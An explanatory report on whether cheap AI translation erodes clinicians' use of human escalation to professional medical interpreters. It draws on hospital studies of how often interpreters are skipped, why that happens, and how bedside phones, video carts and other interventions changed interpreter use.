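# Whether cheap automation erodes the use of human escalation paths: evidence from medical interpreting

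## What is a human escalation path, and why study it through hospital interpreters?

A human escalation path is the route that takes a case from a machine, or from a non-expert, to a human expert. Many AI products include one, such as a customer-service chatbot that offers a live agent or a translation app that offers a live interpreter. The path protects people only if someone uses it, and hospitals have decades of experience with whether people do. When a doctor and a patient share no language, the doctor can usually call a professional interpreter, someone trained and qualified to interpret in medical settings, on site, by phone or by video. Very often the doctor does not call. AI translation now gives doctors another cheap option, so medical interpreting is a good place to study whether people use a human expert less when they have a machine and the human is optional.

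### One visit, three ways of talking

A family doctor in Los Angeles has fifteen minutes with a patient who speaks Spanish and very little English. In American law and research, this patient has limited English proficiency, which means they speak English less than "very well". *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 25 million people in the United States have limited English proficiency. The doctor can manage without an interpreter, turn on an AI interpreter or call a professional one.

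"Getting by" means managing the visit without a professional interpreter. For *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients*, Quigley, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 primary care providers at a network of clinics in Los Angeles and Orange Counties. The providers described pointing at body parts, nodding and head-shaking, using a few Spanish phrases, and having a nurse go over the instructions afterwards. Doctors also turn to ad hoc interpreters, untrained people who interpret because they are at hand. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, these were bilingual relatives, clinical staff and administrative staff.

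Getting by without a professional interpreter avoids an interpreter's fee, but it doesn't always save time. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review, reports timings that Fagan and colleagues took in an outpatient setting. Providers spent 34.4 minutes on a visit with an ad hoc interpreter, 36.3 minutes with a phone interpreter and 26.8 minutes with a professional interpreter in the room.

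*AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) reports 2025 prices collected from Californian health plans, providers and vendors. Phone interpreting cost about $2 to $5 a minute, or $20 to $50 for a ten-minute conversation, and video usually cost more. On-site interpreting cost about $45 to $150 or more an hour, with a minimum charge. Translation, the trade's term for written work, cost about $0.10 to $0.30 a word, or $50 to $150 for a 500-word discharge sheet. A reviewer can correct a written translation before the patient sees it, but there is no time to do this with live speech.

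Prices elsewhere can be much lower. A US government contract on GSA Advantage, the federal purchasing catalogue, prices Spanish phone interpreting at $0.938 a minute, and LanguageLine's British price list, the *Interpreting Service Agreement* (2025), prices on-demand video at £0.99.

An employed doctor seldom pays any of this, but does lose time. The providers whom Quigley and colleagues interviewed said that set-up alone took 3 to 5 minutes of a 15- to 20-minute visit. One worked in a clinic with 8 iPads for 17 exam rooms and sometimes had to go looking for an iPad. The conversation is also slower because the doctor has to stop after every sentence or two. *Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology* (Anisman, Pudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies find a total of 5 to 10 extra minutes, though a minority find no extra time.

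An AI interpreter is software that recognises speech, translates it and speaks the translation in near real time. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a system built at UTHealth Houston and estimated its running cost at $0.03 to $0.04 for a ten-minute conversation, against $6.90 to $10.60 for a phone or video interpreter. That is a saving of more than 99%, but the estimate covers the cost of computing, not the price a hospital would pay a vendor. Boostlingo, a company that sells both kinds of interpreting, advertises AI at up to 42% less per minute than a human. Consumer devices are a one-time purchase, and Anisman and colleagues give prices of $249 for Apple's AirPods earphones and $379 for Meta's AI glasses.

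The same team timed both devices in short, scripted mock visits in Spanish under ideal conditions. The visits took 8.34 minutes on average with an interpreter in the room, 7.18 with the glasses and 5.62 with the earphones, which translate while the other person is still speaking. Systems that translate turn by turn are slower. LingualAI needed 9.7 seconds per message, so thirty messages would involve nearly five minutes of waiting. A busy doctor probably saves time more reliably at the start of the visit, by not having to wait for an interpreter.

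### How the machine works and how a human comes in

Most AI interpreters are a chain of separate programs. LingualAI has five stages. It captures the voice, converts it to text, refines the text using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary, translates it, and reads the translation aloud. Singh and colleagues point out that a mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. Even if the translation step works perfectly, it may be translating the wrong sentence. In the trial of wearable devices, "liver disease" became "liberty disease", and one device missed the word "not", which reversed an instruction. The doctor and the patient each know only one of the two languages, so neither can easily compare the translation with what was said.

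Commercial products therefore let users switch to a human. LanguageLine, an interpreting company, sells an automated interpreter in 10 languages for routine calls such as booking an appointment. The company says users can reach a human by pressing "0" or saying a phrase such as "I need a live interpreter", and that the system can also transfer the call by itself. It says more than 25,000 human interpreters are available to take over without disrupting the conversation.

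Heldenberg, the chief executive of a competitor, No Barrier, describes a rougher handoff in *Human Escalation*. On most platforms, according to Heldenberg, the patient or the provider has to start the switch by hand. The AI session then ends, and they begin again with an interpreter who has no record of what they have already covered. Both accounts come from companies with something to sell, and neither gives a transfer time. The difference between them matters because a restart can use up the minutes that the AI saved. Haynes notes that the newer AI-first companies do not run large interpreter networks of their own, so their handoffs depend on interpreters employed elsewhere.

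Pressing "0" is an example of optional escalation, which happens only if the user chooses it. Required escalation applies a rule that an expert must handle defined cases, whatever the user thinks. Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, propose such a rule for consent discussions, complex diagnoses, mental health and end-of-life care, with AI limited to supporting documentation or review. The system starts automatic escalation when it detects a trigger. For example, the start-up Opalite Health sorts content into three levels of risk, and its system flags the upper two for human review.

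These types overlap in practice. Kokorelias and colleagues also include a stop-rule that requires the clinician to defer to an interpreter if comprehension is uncertain. But somebody has to notice the uncertainty, and a clinician who feels confident will never apply the rule. Singh and colleagues propose a mix of triggers for LingualAI: a low confidence score, an ambiguous term, a high-stakes decision, an emotionally charged conversation, or a request from the user. Software can compute a confidence score directly, but it is less clear whether it can recognise an emotionally charged conversation.

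### Escalation rate and expert involvement

A hospital that wants to know whether its escalation path works will probably first check the escalation rate, the share of cases begun with the machine that go on to a human expert. This rate is simple to collect but easy to misread. Expert involvement, the share of all cases in which a human expert takes part from the start or after escalation, matters more for patients.

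Suppose a clinic has 100 visits a month in which the doctor and patient don't share a language. The doctors call a professional interpreter for 40 of them and manage without one for the other 60. The clinic then buys an AI interpreter. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| | Before the machine | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional from the start | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Getting by | 60 | 0 | 0 |
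| Begun with the machine | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Escalated to a professional | none | 6 | 9 |
| Escalation rate | none | 10% | 10% |
| Expert involvement | 40% | 46% | 19% |

In outcome A, doctors use the machine only for visits where they would otherwise have managed without a professional interpreter. This is gap-filling, and expert involvement rises slightly because a few of those visits now reach an interpreter. In outcome B, doctors also use the machine for 30 visits that would have gone to an interpreter. This is substitution, and expert involvement falls by more than half, even though the escalation rate is 10% in both outcomes.

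The change in the number of visits with an expert equals the number of escalations minus the number of substituted visits. That gives 6 − 0 = +6 in outcome A and 9 − 30 = −21 in outcome B. The clinic in outcome B would need an escalation rate of 30 in 90, or 33%, to return to its old level of expert involvement. Both clinics have a 10% escalation rate, so a vendor who reports only that rate leaves out whether expert involvement rose or fell.

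Something like substitution has happened without any machine. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings* (Gutman, Rojas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 attempts to change how clinicians use interpreters. In one of them, Mazor and colleagues (2002) gave doctors in an American paediatric emergency department a ten-week course in medical Spanish. Use of professional interpreters with Spanish-speaking families fell from 55% of visits to 29%. The doctors seem to have used their own limited Spanish, which was always available, instead of calling an interpreter. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study compared only 85 visits before the course with 58 after it and relied on clinicians' reports.

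It can be hard to tell substitution from gap-filling, because the difference depends on what the doctor would otherwise have done. Boostlingo's press release *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 123 healthcare leaders about routine, lower-risk conversations. One in five said they would use AI immediately, and roughly three in four said they would turn to it once the wait for a human passed five minutes. If a doctor turned to AI in the sixth minute, the session log would look the same whether the doctor would otherwise have kept waiting for an interpreter (substitution) or given up and started pointing (gap-filling).

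The question is whether adding the machine lowers expert involvement compared with the same service without it, and in which cases. The comparison has to be with the same service because a clinic that rarely called interpreters before will have low expert involvement afterwards too, whatever the machine does. The type of case matters because losing the interpreter from a scheduling call is much less serious than losing one from a consent discussion. Expert involvement can also fall as a percentage without any patient losing an interpreter, if nurses start using the machine for small overnight conversations that nobody would have attempted before.

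### What the comparison can and cannot carry

Interpreters are a useful case because clinicians have weaker excuses for not calling them than for not calling other experts. An interpreter can often be reached by phone, is often free to the clinician, and is required by law in many places. Clinicians nevertheless do without one in an estimated 31% to 88% of encounters, according to figures collected by Gutman and colleagues. British Columbia has paid for interpreting for family doctors since 2017, yet they use it in fewer than 10% of appropriate cases, according to the review *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada*, so cost to the doctor cannot be the whole explanation. Hospitals can also count calls to interpreters, and researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to raise the number.

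Hospitals are now adding AI translation to their existing interpreter services. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is trying out an AI translation tool in 10 languages across its hospitals and clinics (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*).

The comparison is weakest in what doctors used instead of an interpreter. Before machine translation, a doctor who skipped the interpreter relied on a relative or a few words of Spanish, and a doctor who is pointing and nodding can hardly miss that some meaning is being lost. A machine that answers in full sentences gives much less warning. The history of interpreters may therefore understate how readily people will skip an expert once a fluent machine is available.

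Automation could also increase the use of interpreters by making them easier to call. Calling one has meant finding a tablet and typing in the patient's number, the doctor's number and the location. From inside an AI session, it may take a single key press, and some of the doctors who skip interpreters today might then call one.

The expert's role also differs between hospital interpreting and other services. An interpreter relays what two people say to each other and leaves the medical decision to the doctor. In other services, the person asking for help often hands over the decision itself, and may be a customer with no training. The interpreter evidence should apply best where a professional who is short of time has to judge whether the help already available is good enough.

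## How often do clinicians skip an available interpreter, and why?

Gutman and colleagues collected estimates of how often clinicians do without a professional interpreter, but the estimates vary too widely to be much use alone. Researchers count anything from single conversations to whole hospital stays. Access also varies, from clinics that can reach an interpreter by phone to those that wait days for a rare language. To study optional escalation, we need to know how often clinicians didn't call an interpreter when they could have.

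### Where interpreters were available

*Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters When Caring for Patients* (Seremetkoska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, cites a finding that 66% of inpatients with limited English proficiency at a well-resourced American academic hospital had no interpreter during their stay. It also cites a British university hospital where only 2 of the 80 consultations that needed a trained interpreter had one. The evidence for the American figure is much stronger.

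*Use of interpreters by physicians for hospitalized limited English proficient patients* (López, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 4,224 patients on a hospital's general medicine service, of whom 564 reported limited English. Of these, 65.8% had no documented interpreter visit, and 16.8% had one only with a nurse or other non-physician. The remaining 17.4% had a documented conversation with a doctor through an interpreter.

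If a doctor used a phone interpreter and didn't record it, the patient could still be counted in the 65.8%, so the true share without an interpreter may be lower. But one documented conversation through an interpreter was enough to exclude a patient from that group, however long the stay.

Many patients who get an interpreter may have only one interpreted conversation during their hospital stay. *The experience of interpreter access and language discordant clinical encounters* (White, Plompen and colleagues, 2018) reports an audit of the records of 100 inpatients who had used an interpreter at two hospitals run by Monash Health, the Melbourne service now trying out AI translation. The patients' average age was 80. They had 211 interpreter sessions in total, with a median of one per patient for the whole admission. Relatives interpreted for at least 49 of the 100.

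Patients report higher rates of interpreter use. In *Patterns of Interpreter Use for Hospitalized Patients with Limited English Proficiency*, Schenker, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2011) asked 234 Spanish- and Chinese-speaking inpatients in the United States about interpreters during their stay. Of these patients, 57% reported having some kind of interpreter with the physician at admission, 60% with physicians later in the stay, and 37% with nurses. These figures include interpreters who weren't professionals, so they don't contradict the lower rate in the records.

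University Hospital Basel offers interpreters on site and by phone in more than a hundred languages. Würth, Reiter-Theil and colleagues (2018), in *"Getting by" in a Swiss Tertiary Hospital*, observed 32 outpatient consultations there and counted 6 with a professional interpreter, 2 with relatives, 1 with bilingual staff and 23 in German. The 26 consultations without a professional interpreter can't all be counted as doctors skipping one, because the researchers picked patients by the Turkish and Albanian names on the clinic schedule, and some of them presumably spoke good German. The study is more useful for its 94 interviews, which covered both sides of the same conversations.

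### Where access was poor or unknown

The British figure of 2 in 80 comes from a 2010 audit by Madgulla, Giddings and Kamal for Moorfields Eye Hospital, which covered four clinic days at an outreach clinic in Ealing. Seremetkoska and colleagues do not report whether staff could have called an interpreter on those days. The audit shows that one eye clinic almost never used trained interpreters, but it doesn't support a claim about British hospitals in general.

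*The Unmet Need for Interpreting Provision in UK Primary Care* (2011) records 290 general practice consultations held in a language other than English. In 222 of them, the practitioner spoke the patient's language and used no interpreter. In the other 68, a relative or friend interpreted 57 times and a professional 6 times, so professionals interpreted in 9% of these consultations and 2% of all 290. Practitioners rated themselves at least moderately good at the language in only 181 of the 290, so they probably conducted some of the 222 with limited command of it. Five of the six professional interpreters worked in the same practice, which suggests that access or habits differed a great deal between practices.

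Memory clinics use professional interpreters far more often. *A National Memory Clinic Survey to Assess Provision* (2021) found that 13 of 20 services in England and Wales used them in more than 70% of the cases that called for an interpreter. Services turned to relatives mostly because no professional was available in the patient's language. The rate is probably high because a memory assessment consists largely of questions and answers, so a clinician who makes do without an interpreter has very little to assess.

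Chen and colleagues surveyed 230 American primary care doctors between October 2024 and April 2025. About half (50.4%) said they always or often used at least one type of professional interpreter, and 53.0% said the same of ad hoc interpreters. Regular use of professionals was 28% in private practice and 68% in large medical groups. The true rates of professional use may well be lower, because doctors may overstate their own use and only 35.5% of those eligible responded.

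| Source | Setting | Access to professionals | Cases counted | Interpreter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| López and colleagues | US academic hospital | Good | 564 inpatients with limited English | 34% had at least one documented visit |
| Schenker and colleagues | US inpatients | Unclear | 234 inpatients with limited English | 57% at admission, of any kind |
| Würth and colleagues | Basel outpatient clinics | Good | 32 consultations, some needing no interpreter | 6 professional |
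| Moorfields audit | Eye clinic in Ealing | Unclear | 80 consultations needing an interpreter | 2 trained |
| *The Unmet Need for Interpreting Provision in UK Primary Care* | British general practice | Uneven | 68 consultations in which the practitioner did not use the patient's language alone | 6 professional |

### The residents who got by

While training as a doctor at Columbia, Lisa Diamond began to find it "crazy" that many colleagues relied on imperfect Spanish instead of interpreters, the Yale Daily News reported. Diamond later moved to Yale and, with colleagues there and at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), interviewed 20 internal medicine residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) at two urban teaching hospitals, one on each coast. Both hospitals had interpreters for up to 170 languages readily available on site or by phone, according to UCSF's *Study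 explores underuse of interpreters in hospitals* (2009). The interviewers asked residents about a time they had used an interpreter, a time they had not, and how they had decided.

Four themes recurred. The residents knew that they called interpreters too seldom, and they described what they did instead as "getting by." When they considered calling an interpreter, they weighed what the conversation might add to a clinical decision against the time it would take. Sometimes they didn't consider it, because a relative was in the room or they could use their own second language. They also treated getting by as normal, even though they knew that these patients were not receiving equal care.

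The third theme, convenience, is the most relevant to cheap automation. A doctor who already has some way of talking to the patient may never think about using an interpreter, so improving the interpreter service might not change what the doctor does.

When residents did compare, they sorted conversations by their stakes. Pauline Chen (2009), in *When the Patient Gets Lost in Translation*, a newspaper column about the study, gives advance directives and risky medications as examples of high stakes, and the daily visit to a stable patient as low stakes. Chen, a transplant surgeon, admits she did the same with a Spanish-speaking patient after a liver transplant. She asked for interpreters to discuss complications, worrying lab results and the drug regimen. On daily rounds, although interpreters were always available, she pointed at the patient's belly and asked "Dolor?" (pain?), and the patient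 would answer "Un poquito" (a little).

Alicia Fernandez, the study's senior author, told Chen that doctors tend to see communication as something that might change a decision they can already foresee. Hospital patients have other reasons to want to talk. Doctors also have the practical difficulty of guessing a conversation's value before having it.

Green and Nze (2017), in *Language-Based Inequity in Health Care*, describe a case in which that guess was wrong. A 56-year-old Brazilian construction worker who had recently had a hip replacement elsewhere came to hospital with failing kidneys and a few days of nausea. His notes already called him a "poor historian", a term for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Emergency doctors and kidney specialists had seen him without an interpreter, doubting it would be worth the extra time. Nze, then a medical student, called one anyway. The patient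 turned out to be taking high doses of meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which had damaged his kidneys, and he also had a bleeding stomach ulcer. Green and Nze chose this case because it ended dramatically, and most skipped calls surely don't, but it shows that a conversation can seem low-stakes because nobody has yet asked the right question.

The interviews with twenty residents are enough to identify the kinds of reasons doctors give, but not how common each reason is. Residents also work longer hours and have less authority than the senior doctors who supervise them, so their reasons may differ.

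### "No time" can mean several things

Six years later, Hsieh (2015), in *Not just "getting by"*, looked beyond residents. Hsieh ran 8 focus groups and 14 individual interviews with 39 professionals in nursing, mental health, emergency medicine, oncology, and obstetrics and gynaecology. They worked at a large academic medical centre, again one with "excellent" interpreter services. Their choices about interpreters depended on time, the relationships involved in care, the aim of the treatment, and the organisation's rules and resources.

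Hsieh concluded that providers make calculated use of interpreters, deciding whether to call one, and which kind, according to the task. The choice was less deliberate in Diamond's interviews, where convenience could pre-empt it. Both accounts are plausible, since the same nurse might plan carefully for a family meeting and then grab a bilingual colleague to ask a patient about pain.

The providers also meant different things when they talked about time. They worried about disrupting their own schedules, about adding to the workload of others, such as a bilingual nurse who has to leave their own patients to interpret, and about patients whose condition might not allow a wait. Worry about a colleague's workload is a reason to call a professional interpreter, while worry about the schedule is usually a reason not to.

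A quicker connection would remove most of the set-up time, which would help in an emergency. Doctors in Basel already valued phone interpreters for urgent cases, such as a patient who arrives with heavy bleeding. But a quicker connection would not speed up the interpreted conversation that follows.

The hospital's timetable also led doctors in White and colleagues' focus groups to delay using interpreters. They did not want interpreters to prolong the morning ward round, because they had to order investigations before the diagnostic departments wound down in the early afternoon. They waited until after the round to use an interpreter and often asked a junior doctor to arrange one. Patients therefore heard little for long stretches and then received a great deal of information in one session.

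### Weighing the reasons

Interviews can't measure how much each reason counts, so Molina, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *What Weighs into a Clinician's Decision to Request an Interpreter*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 93 clinicians at a large urban academic medical centre. Participants in this kind of experiment choose between imagined cases that differ in several features at once, rather than rating reasons directly. For example, a clinician might choose between a simple visit with a patient who speaks little English and a complicated one with a patient whose daughter speaks both languages. Researchers can then use a statistical model to estimate, from many such choices, how much each feature affects the decision.

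Molina and colleagues described each encounter by seven attributes. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's preferences separately but uses the pattern across the whole group to make those estimates more stable. This helps because no one answers enough questions to determine their own preferences exactly.

The results take the form of relative importances. The usual calculation starts with the score that the model gives to each version, or level, of an attribute. The gap between an attribute's highest and lowest scores is its range, and

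importance of an attribute = its range ÷ the sum of all seven ranges.

Suppose a clinician's score for requesting an interpreter changes by 2.7 points when the patient's English goes from good enough to poor, by 1.9 points each for clinical complexity and a bilingual relative, and by a total of 3.5 points for the other four attributes. These ranges add up to 10, so English proficiency has an importance of 27%.

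These invented numbers are close to the real result. Whether the patient's English seemed good enough for the encounter had an importance of 27.1%, followed by clinical complexity at 19.4% and the presence of a bilingual family member at 18.8%. The other four attributes shared the remaining 34.7%. If all seven had counted equally, each would have had 14.3%.

The 27.1% is not the share of clinicians who gave that reason, nor the amount by which good English lowers the chance that a clinician calls an interpreter. It also depends on the cases the researchers wrote, because a wider contrast between simple and complex encounters would have made complexity look more important. The clinicians were choosing on a screen, with no patients in the waiting room, and real time pressure might well change how the reasons rank.

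Even so, the presence of an untrained relative mattered about as much as the complexity of the medicine. The percentages show the size of an effect but not its direction. Molina and colleagues take this one to mean that clinicians rely on informal interpretation when it is available, which fits what the residents told Diamond.

The factor with the most weight is more worrying, because it depends on the clinician's own impression of the patient's English. Würth and colleagues found that doctors in Basel judged a patient's German partly by facial expression, body language and confidence. One doctor took a woman's firm request for an iron infusion as a sign that there was no language barrier. Another couldn't tell whether a patient, Mr Begolli, was failing to follow his treatment because of language or intelligence. Mr Begolli told the researchers that he had hearing loss, which he had not mentioned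 to the doctor. A clinician who misjudges how much a patient understands will also misjudge the need for an interpreter, and the conversation may not reveal the mistake.

Hospital records provide some evidence that doctors use interpreters more often in complex cases. López and colleagues found that patients whose doctors used an interpreter tended to stay longer than patients with limited English who never had one. The researchers suggest that doctors may be saving interpreters for the sickest patients. But a longer stay also gives doctors more chances to call an interpreter, which could explain the link instead.

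### Patients who refuse, and interpreters whom clinicians doubt

Clinicians sometimes skip an interpreter because the patient doesn't want one. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 78% of primary care doctors said that patients' refusal of a professional interpreter or preference for a relative or friend affected care at least sometimes. The same percentage reported logistical barriers. In the memory clinics, patient refusal was the second most common reason for using relatives, after a shortage of interpreters.

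Patients refuse interpreters for various reasons. One woman in Basel told Würth and colleagues that she wanted to manage on her own, although the interview suggested that her German was limited. In a Norwegian study that Seremetkoska and colleagues reviewed, nurses described patients who turned down an interpreter from their own small community because they wanted to keep their illness private. Using a relative instead may not protect that privacy, but patients are entitled to choose whom they trust with the information.

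Other apparent refusals come from misunderstandings. Some patients in Basel feared that they would have to pay, and others didn't know the service existed. Mr Begolli would have liked an interpreter and knew that the hospital covered the cost, but he didn't ask because he still feared trouble with his health insurance. His doctor called him "probably a model example" of a patient who might need an interpreter but, when asked, said he didn't know why he hadn't called one.

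A hospital can't assume that every visit without an interpreter is the doctor's failure or that every refusal is an informed choice. Doctors' reports of patient preference also deserve some caution, because they shift responsibility away from the doctor. In White and colleagues' focus groups, clinicians agreed that staff decided whether an interpreter was necessary based on their own perceptions rather than on the needs patients expressed.

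Clinicians less commonly doubt the quality of the interpreting. Thirty per cent of the doctors surveyed by Chen and colleagues said that concerns about the accuracy of professional interpreting affected their care at least sometimes. The providers Hsieh studied lacked confidence that interpreters understood clinical complexities, and found it harder to build a relationship with a patient through a third person. Nurses complained of interpreters who didn't know medical terms, and of phone interpreters who couldn't see the patient's body language. Yet Seremetkoska and colleagues reviewed the experiences of 416 nurses in eight countries with interpreters and describe them as overwhelmingly positive.

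A clinician who doubts a professional interpreter's accuracy has a reason to skip the call even when it is free and instant. But the usual alternative is hardly more accurate. One doctor in Basel had to discuss sexual intercourse with a patient through her husband, whose German was so limited that the doctor used a water bottle to explain "watery". The doctor couldn't tell whether he was passing on what she said.

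### How getting by becomes normal

Many of these clinicians knew that the care was worse and carried on. Researchers call it normalisation when a practice that people recognise as substandard becomes an ordinary part of the job. One resident in Diamond's study said that a shorter history and examination was acceptable for the moment because someone would talk to the patient properly later. The same resident admitted that "it does not seem all that fair", since English-speaking patients got a conversation even on a busy night. Leaving the conversation for later is easy for each doctor to justify, but it fails if everyone on the team relies on somebody else to call an interpreter. For example, several doctors had seen the Brazilian patient before a student did.

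When working without an interpreter becomes normal, doctors also find substitutes for talking to the patient. White and colleagues held six focus groups with 32 staff, and the doctors among them described taking "the path of least resistance". They began treatment without a full history, checked old letters and reports, and ordered extra tests. Some saw a test as the efficient choice because they could request one by filling in a form, while the interpreter booking system was "clunky". The cost of working without an interpreter is therefore hard to see, because the hospital's accounts list the extra tests but don't show that they replaced a conversation.

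The doctors said they had grown comfortable acting on partial information and acknowledged that this could lead to errors. One wanted some structure that would show when they were nearing the limits of safety and had to call for help. In effect, this doctor was asking for an escalation trigger that did not depend on their own judgement in the moment.

New doctors learn the habit from older ones. Green and Nze describe a "hidden curriculum", the lessons that students learn from what their supervisors do rather than from what they teach. Medical and nursing students told Green and colleagues in interviews that supervisors often neither used professional interpreters nor expected students to. They said supervisors valued good communication less than clinical knowledge and even fairly mundane tasks, especially if it took extra time. Students who made the effort to call an interpreter got little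 appreciation.

Doctors who have practiced longer seem to use professional interpreters less. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 24 of 28 doctors with ten years or less in practice regularly used them, compared with 13 of 44 with more than thirty years. The gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the doctors and their practices. Recent graduates may have had better training, or doctors may lose good habits over their careers. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

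The employer's attitude may also matter. Hudelson and Vilpert (2009), in *Overcoming language barriers with foreign-language speaking patients*, surveyed doctors, nurses and social workers at Geneva's university hospitals, where staff had to book interpreters themselves by phone and the department paid. About two thirds preferred ad hoc interpreters, mainly because they were easier to get. Where the clinical service encouraged the use of professional interpreters, 13% of staff had not used one in the past six months, compared with 61% where it gave no guidance. Most staff (65%) said they had received no guidance.

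Encouragement may not explain the higher use of interpreters, because the departments also differed in how often they saw patients with limited French. More than half of the respondents in community medicine, where encouragement was most common, saw such patients more than ten times a month, while most of those in rehabilitation and geriatrics rarely or never saw them. A department that sees such patients every week has more occasions to call an interpreter and more reason to encourage its staff to do so.

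The same problem affects the reasons clinicians give for their own choices. A doctor who blames the wait might call an interpreter more often if the wait disappeared, or might find that the slower conversation was the obstacle. Interviews, surveys and imagined cases can identify conditions worth changing, but they can't show how many more calls would follow. To measure that, a hospital has to change something and count the calls before and after, as several hospitals in Gutman and colleagues' review did.

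## Do clinicians call interpreters more when it is quicker, cheaper or required?

Clinicians usually call interpreters more when it is quicker, cheaper or required, but the gains range from almost nothing to a near-complete change of practice. Of the 39 interventions that Gutman and colleagues reviewed, 37 raised at least one measure of interpreter use. Part of that success probably comes from hospitals publishing interventions that worked more often than those that failed. The reviewers rated only seven studies as having a low risk of bias, and 29 interventions combined several changes, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

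### Video on demand, and doctors who half-speak the language

One of the seven stronger studies, *Language Access Systems Improvement initiative* (Karliner, Gregorich and colleagues, 2024), recorded how much language each doctor and patient shared. It followed a large general medicine practice at UCSF through two changes. Doctors could already book an interpreter in advance or use a phone on the exam room wall, which had poor sound. From May 2014 they could also use video units on carts, which connected them to a professional interpreter on demand. Medical assistants often wheeled the cart in while settling the patient, before the doctor arrived. Around the same time, the health system offered a test to clinicians who rated their own skills in another language as good or better. Those who passed could work in that language without an interpreter.

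Research assistants phoned patients within a week of a visit, in early 2014 and again in 2016–17, and asked who, if anyone, had interpreted. The patients were aged 40 or over and preferred Cantonese, Mandarin or Spanish. In 698 visits the doctor and patient did not fully share a language, and the researchers counted all of these as needing a professional interpreter. The share of these visits that had one rose from 57% to 66% between the two periods.

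| Language shared | Professional used before | Professional used after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient speaks little or no English, doctor only English | 104 of 145 (72%) | 297 of 391 (76%) |
| Doctor partly speaks the patient's language | 10 of 46 (22%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Patient has limited English but speaks it "well", doctor only English | 2 of 11 (18%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| All | 116 of 202 (57%) | 327 of 496 (66%) |

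The overall rise of 8.5 points somewhat overstates the effect of the video carts. Visits where the doctor and patient shared no language, for which doctors had always used interpreters most, made up 72% of the first sample and 79% of the second. If that share had stayed the same, the new rates would have put overall interpreter use at 63%, so about a third of the rise came from the change in the mix of visits.

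The researchers also adjusted for differences between the two patient groups and limited the comparison to 499 similar visits. The odds of having a professional interpreter were then 2.39 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 5.48). That corresponds roughly to a rise from 57% to 76%, with an interval from 58% to 88% for the second figure. The carts probably helped, but the effect could be small or large.

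The differences between the rows are much larger than those between the columns. After the change, the cart was equally easy to use in both kinds of visit, but doctors used a professional interpreter in 76% of visits where they shared no language with the patient and only 32% of those where they partly spoke the patient's language. These partial-match visits made up 21% of the second sample but 44% of the visits without a professional interpreter.

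Doctors seem to use interpreters less when they have a half-adequate substitute, even if an interpreter is close at hand. Few doctors speak partial Cantonese, but an AI interpreter would give all of them a passable way to talk to Cantonese-speaking patients. If they relied on it as they rely on their own partial Spanish, these patients, who now usually get a professional interpreter, would more often go without one, as Spanish-speaking patients usually do.

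The comparison is limited because the group was small and patients who share some language with the doctor may need an interpreter less. A doctor with partial Spanish also told the researchers that patients sometimes turned down an interpreter at the front desk because they thought the doctor didn't need one. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with what residents told Diamond about convenience.

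Some doctors and patients spoke to each other directly while the video interpreter stayed connected as a backup. When their shared language wasn't enough, the interpreter was already listening, so nobody had to decide to call.

The language test could have discouraged doctors from relying on weak skills, but only 21 of the 52 eligible clinicians took it, and 17 passed. Those who rated themselves "good", the group whose real ability is hardest to guess, were the least likely to take it. Testing may still make clinicians less comfortable relying on weak skills. In a 2012 study of trainee paediatricians in Gutman and colleagues' review, the share of non-proficient trainees who felt comfortable using Spanish in simple cases fell from 56% to 39% after testing. These figures show the trainees' reported comfort, not how often they called interpreters.

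Video also displaced other interpreters. The practice still offered bookable in-person interpreters, but the share of eligible visits that used one fell from 41% to 10%, while video reached 48%. Most video calls therefore seem to have replaced another professional rather than served visits that would have had none. This didn't reduce expert involvement, because the video interpreters were professionals too. If doctors switched to an AI interpreter in the same way, expert involvement would fall.

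### A phone at every bedside

Interpreting poses a different problem on hospital wards, because staff talk to patients many times a day, often briefly. In *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates*, Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich (2017) studied an American medicine floor that tried to make it easy to use an interpreter for every conversation. In July 2008 the hospital put a phone with two handsets beside every patient with limited English proficiency. One button connected the doctor and patient to a professional interpreter, day or night, in more than 100 languages. Before then, staff had shared at most five such phones, kept on carts at the nursing station or in locked cabinets.

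Eight months later, the phones were moved away from the bedsides during a remodel, although at least 32 stayed elsewhere on the floor. Calls per discharged patient with limited English had risen from 1.7 before the bedside phones to 7.9 with them, then fell to 5.9 after the move. The fall makes the result more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because a general trend towards using interpreters would not have reversed when the phones were moved.

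Even the peak of 7.9 calls per stay was modest. The average stay was 5.5 days, so that is about 1.4 calls a day, and nurses and doctors surely spoke to most patients more often than that. The phone company's records did not link calls to patients, so some patients may have had many calls and others none.

Having to fetch a phone reduced interpreter calls far more for Spanish speakers than for Chinese speakers. With phones at every bedside, Spanish speakers had 8.5 calls each and Chinese speakers 8.7. Once staff had to fetch a phone, the Chinese figure fell to 7.4 and the Spanish figure to 4.3. The researchers suspect that staff who knew some Spanish went back to using it instead of calling. An AI interpreter could give staff a similar alternative in every language it covers, so a slow or awkward handoff to a human interpreter may reduce calls more than the same delay does today.

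Readmissions within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 13.4% among patients with limited English while the phones were at the bedside, then rose to 20.3%. Among English speakers on the same floor, they rose from 16.7% to 19.7%, then fell to 17.6%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but part of it comes from the unexplained rise among English speakers. Length of stay did not change.

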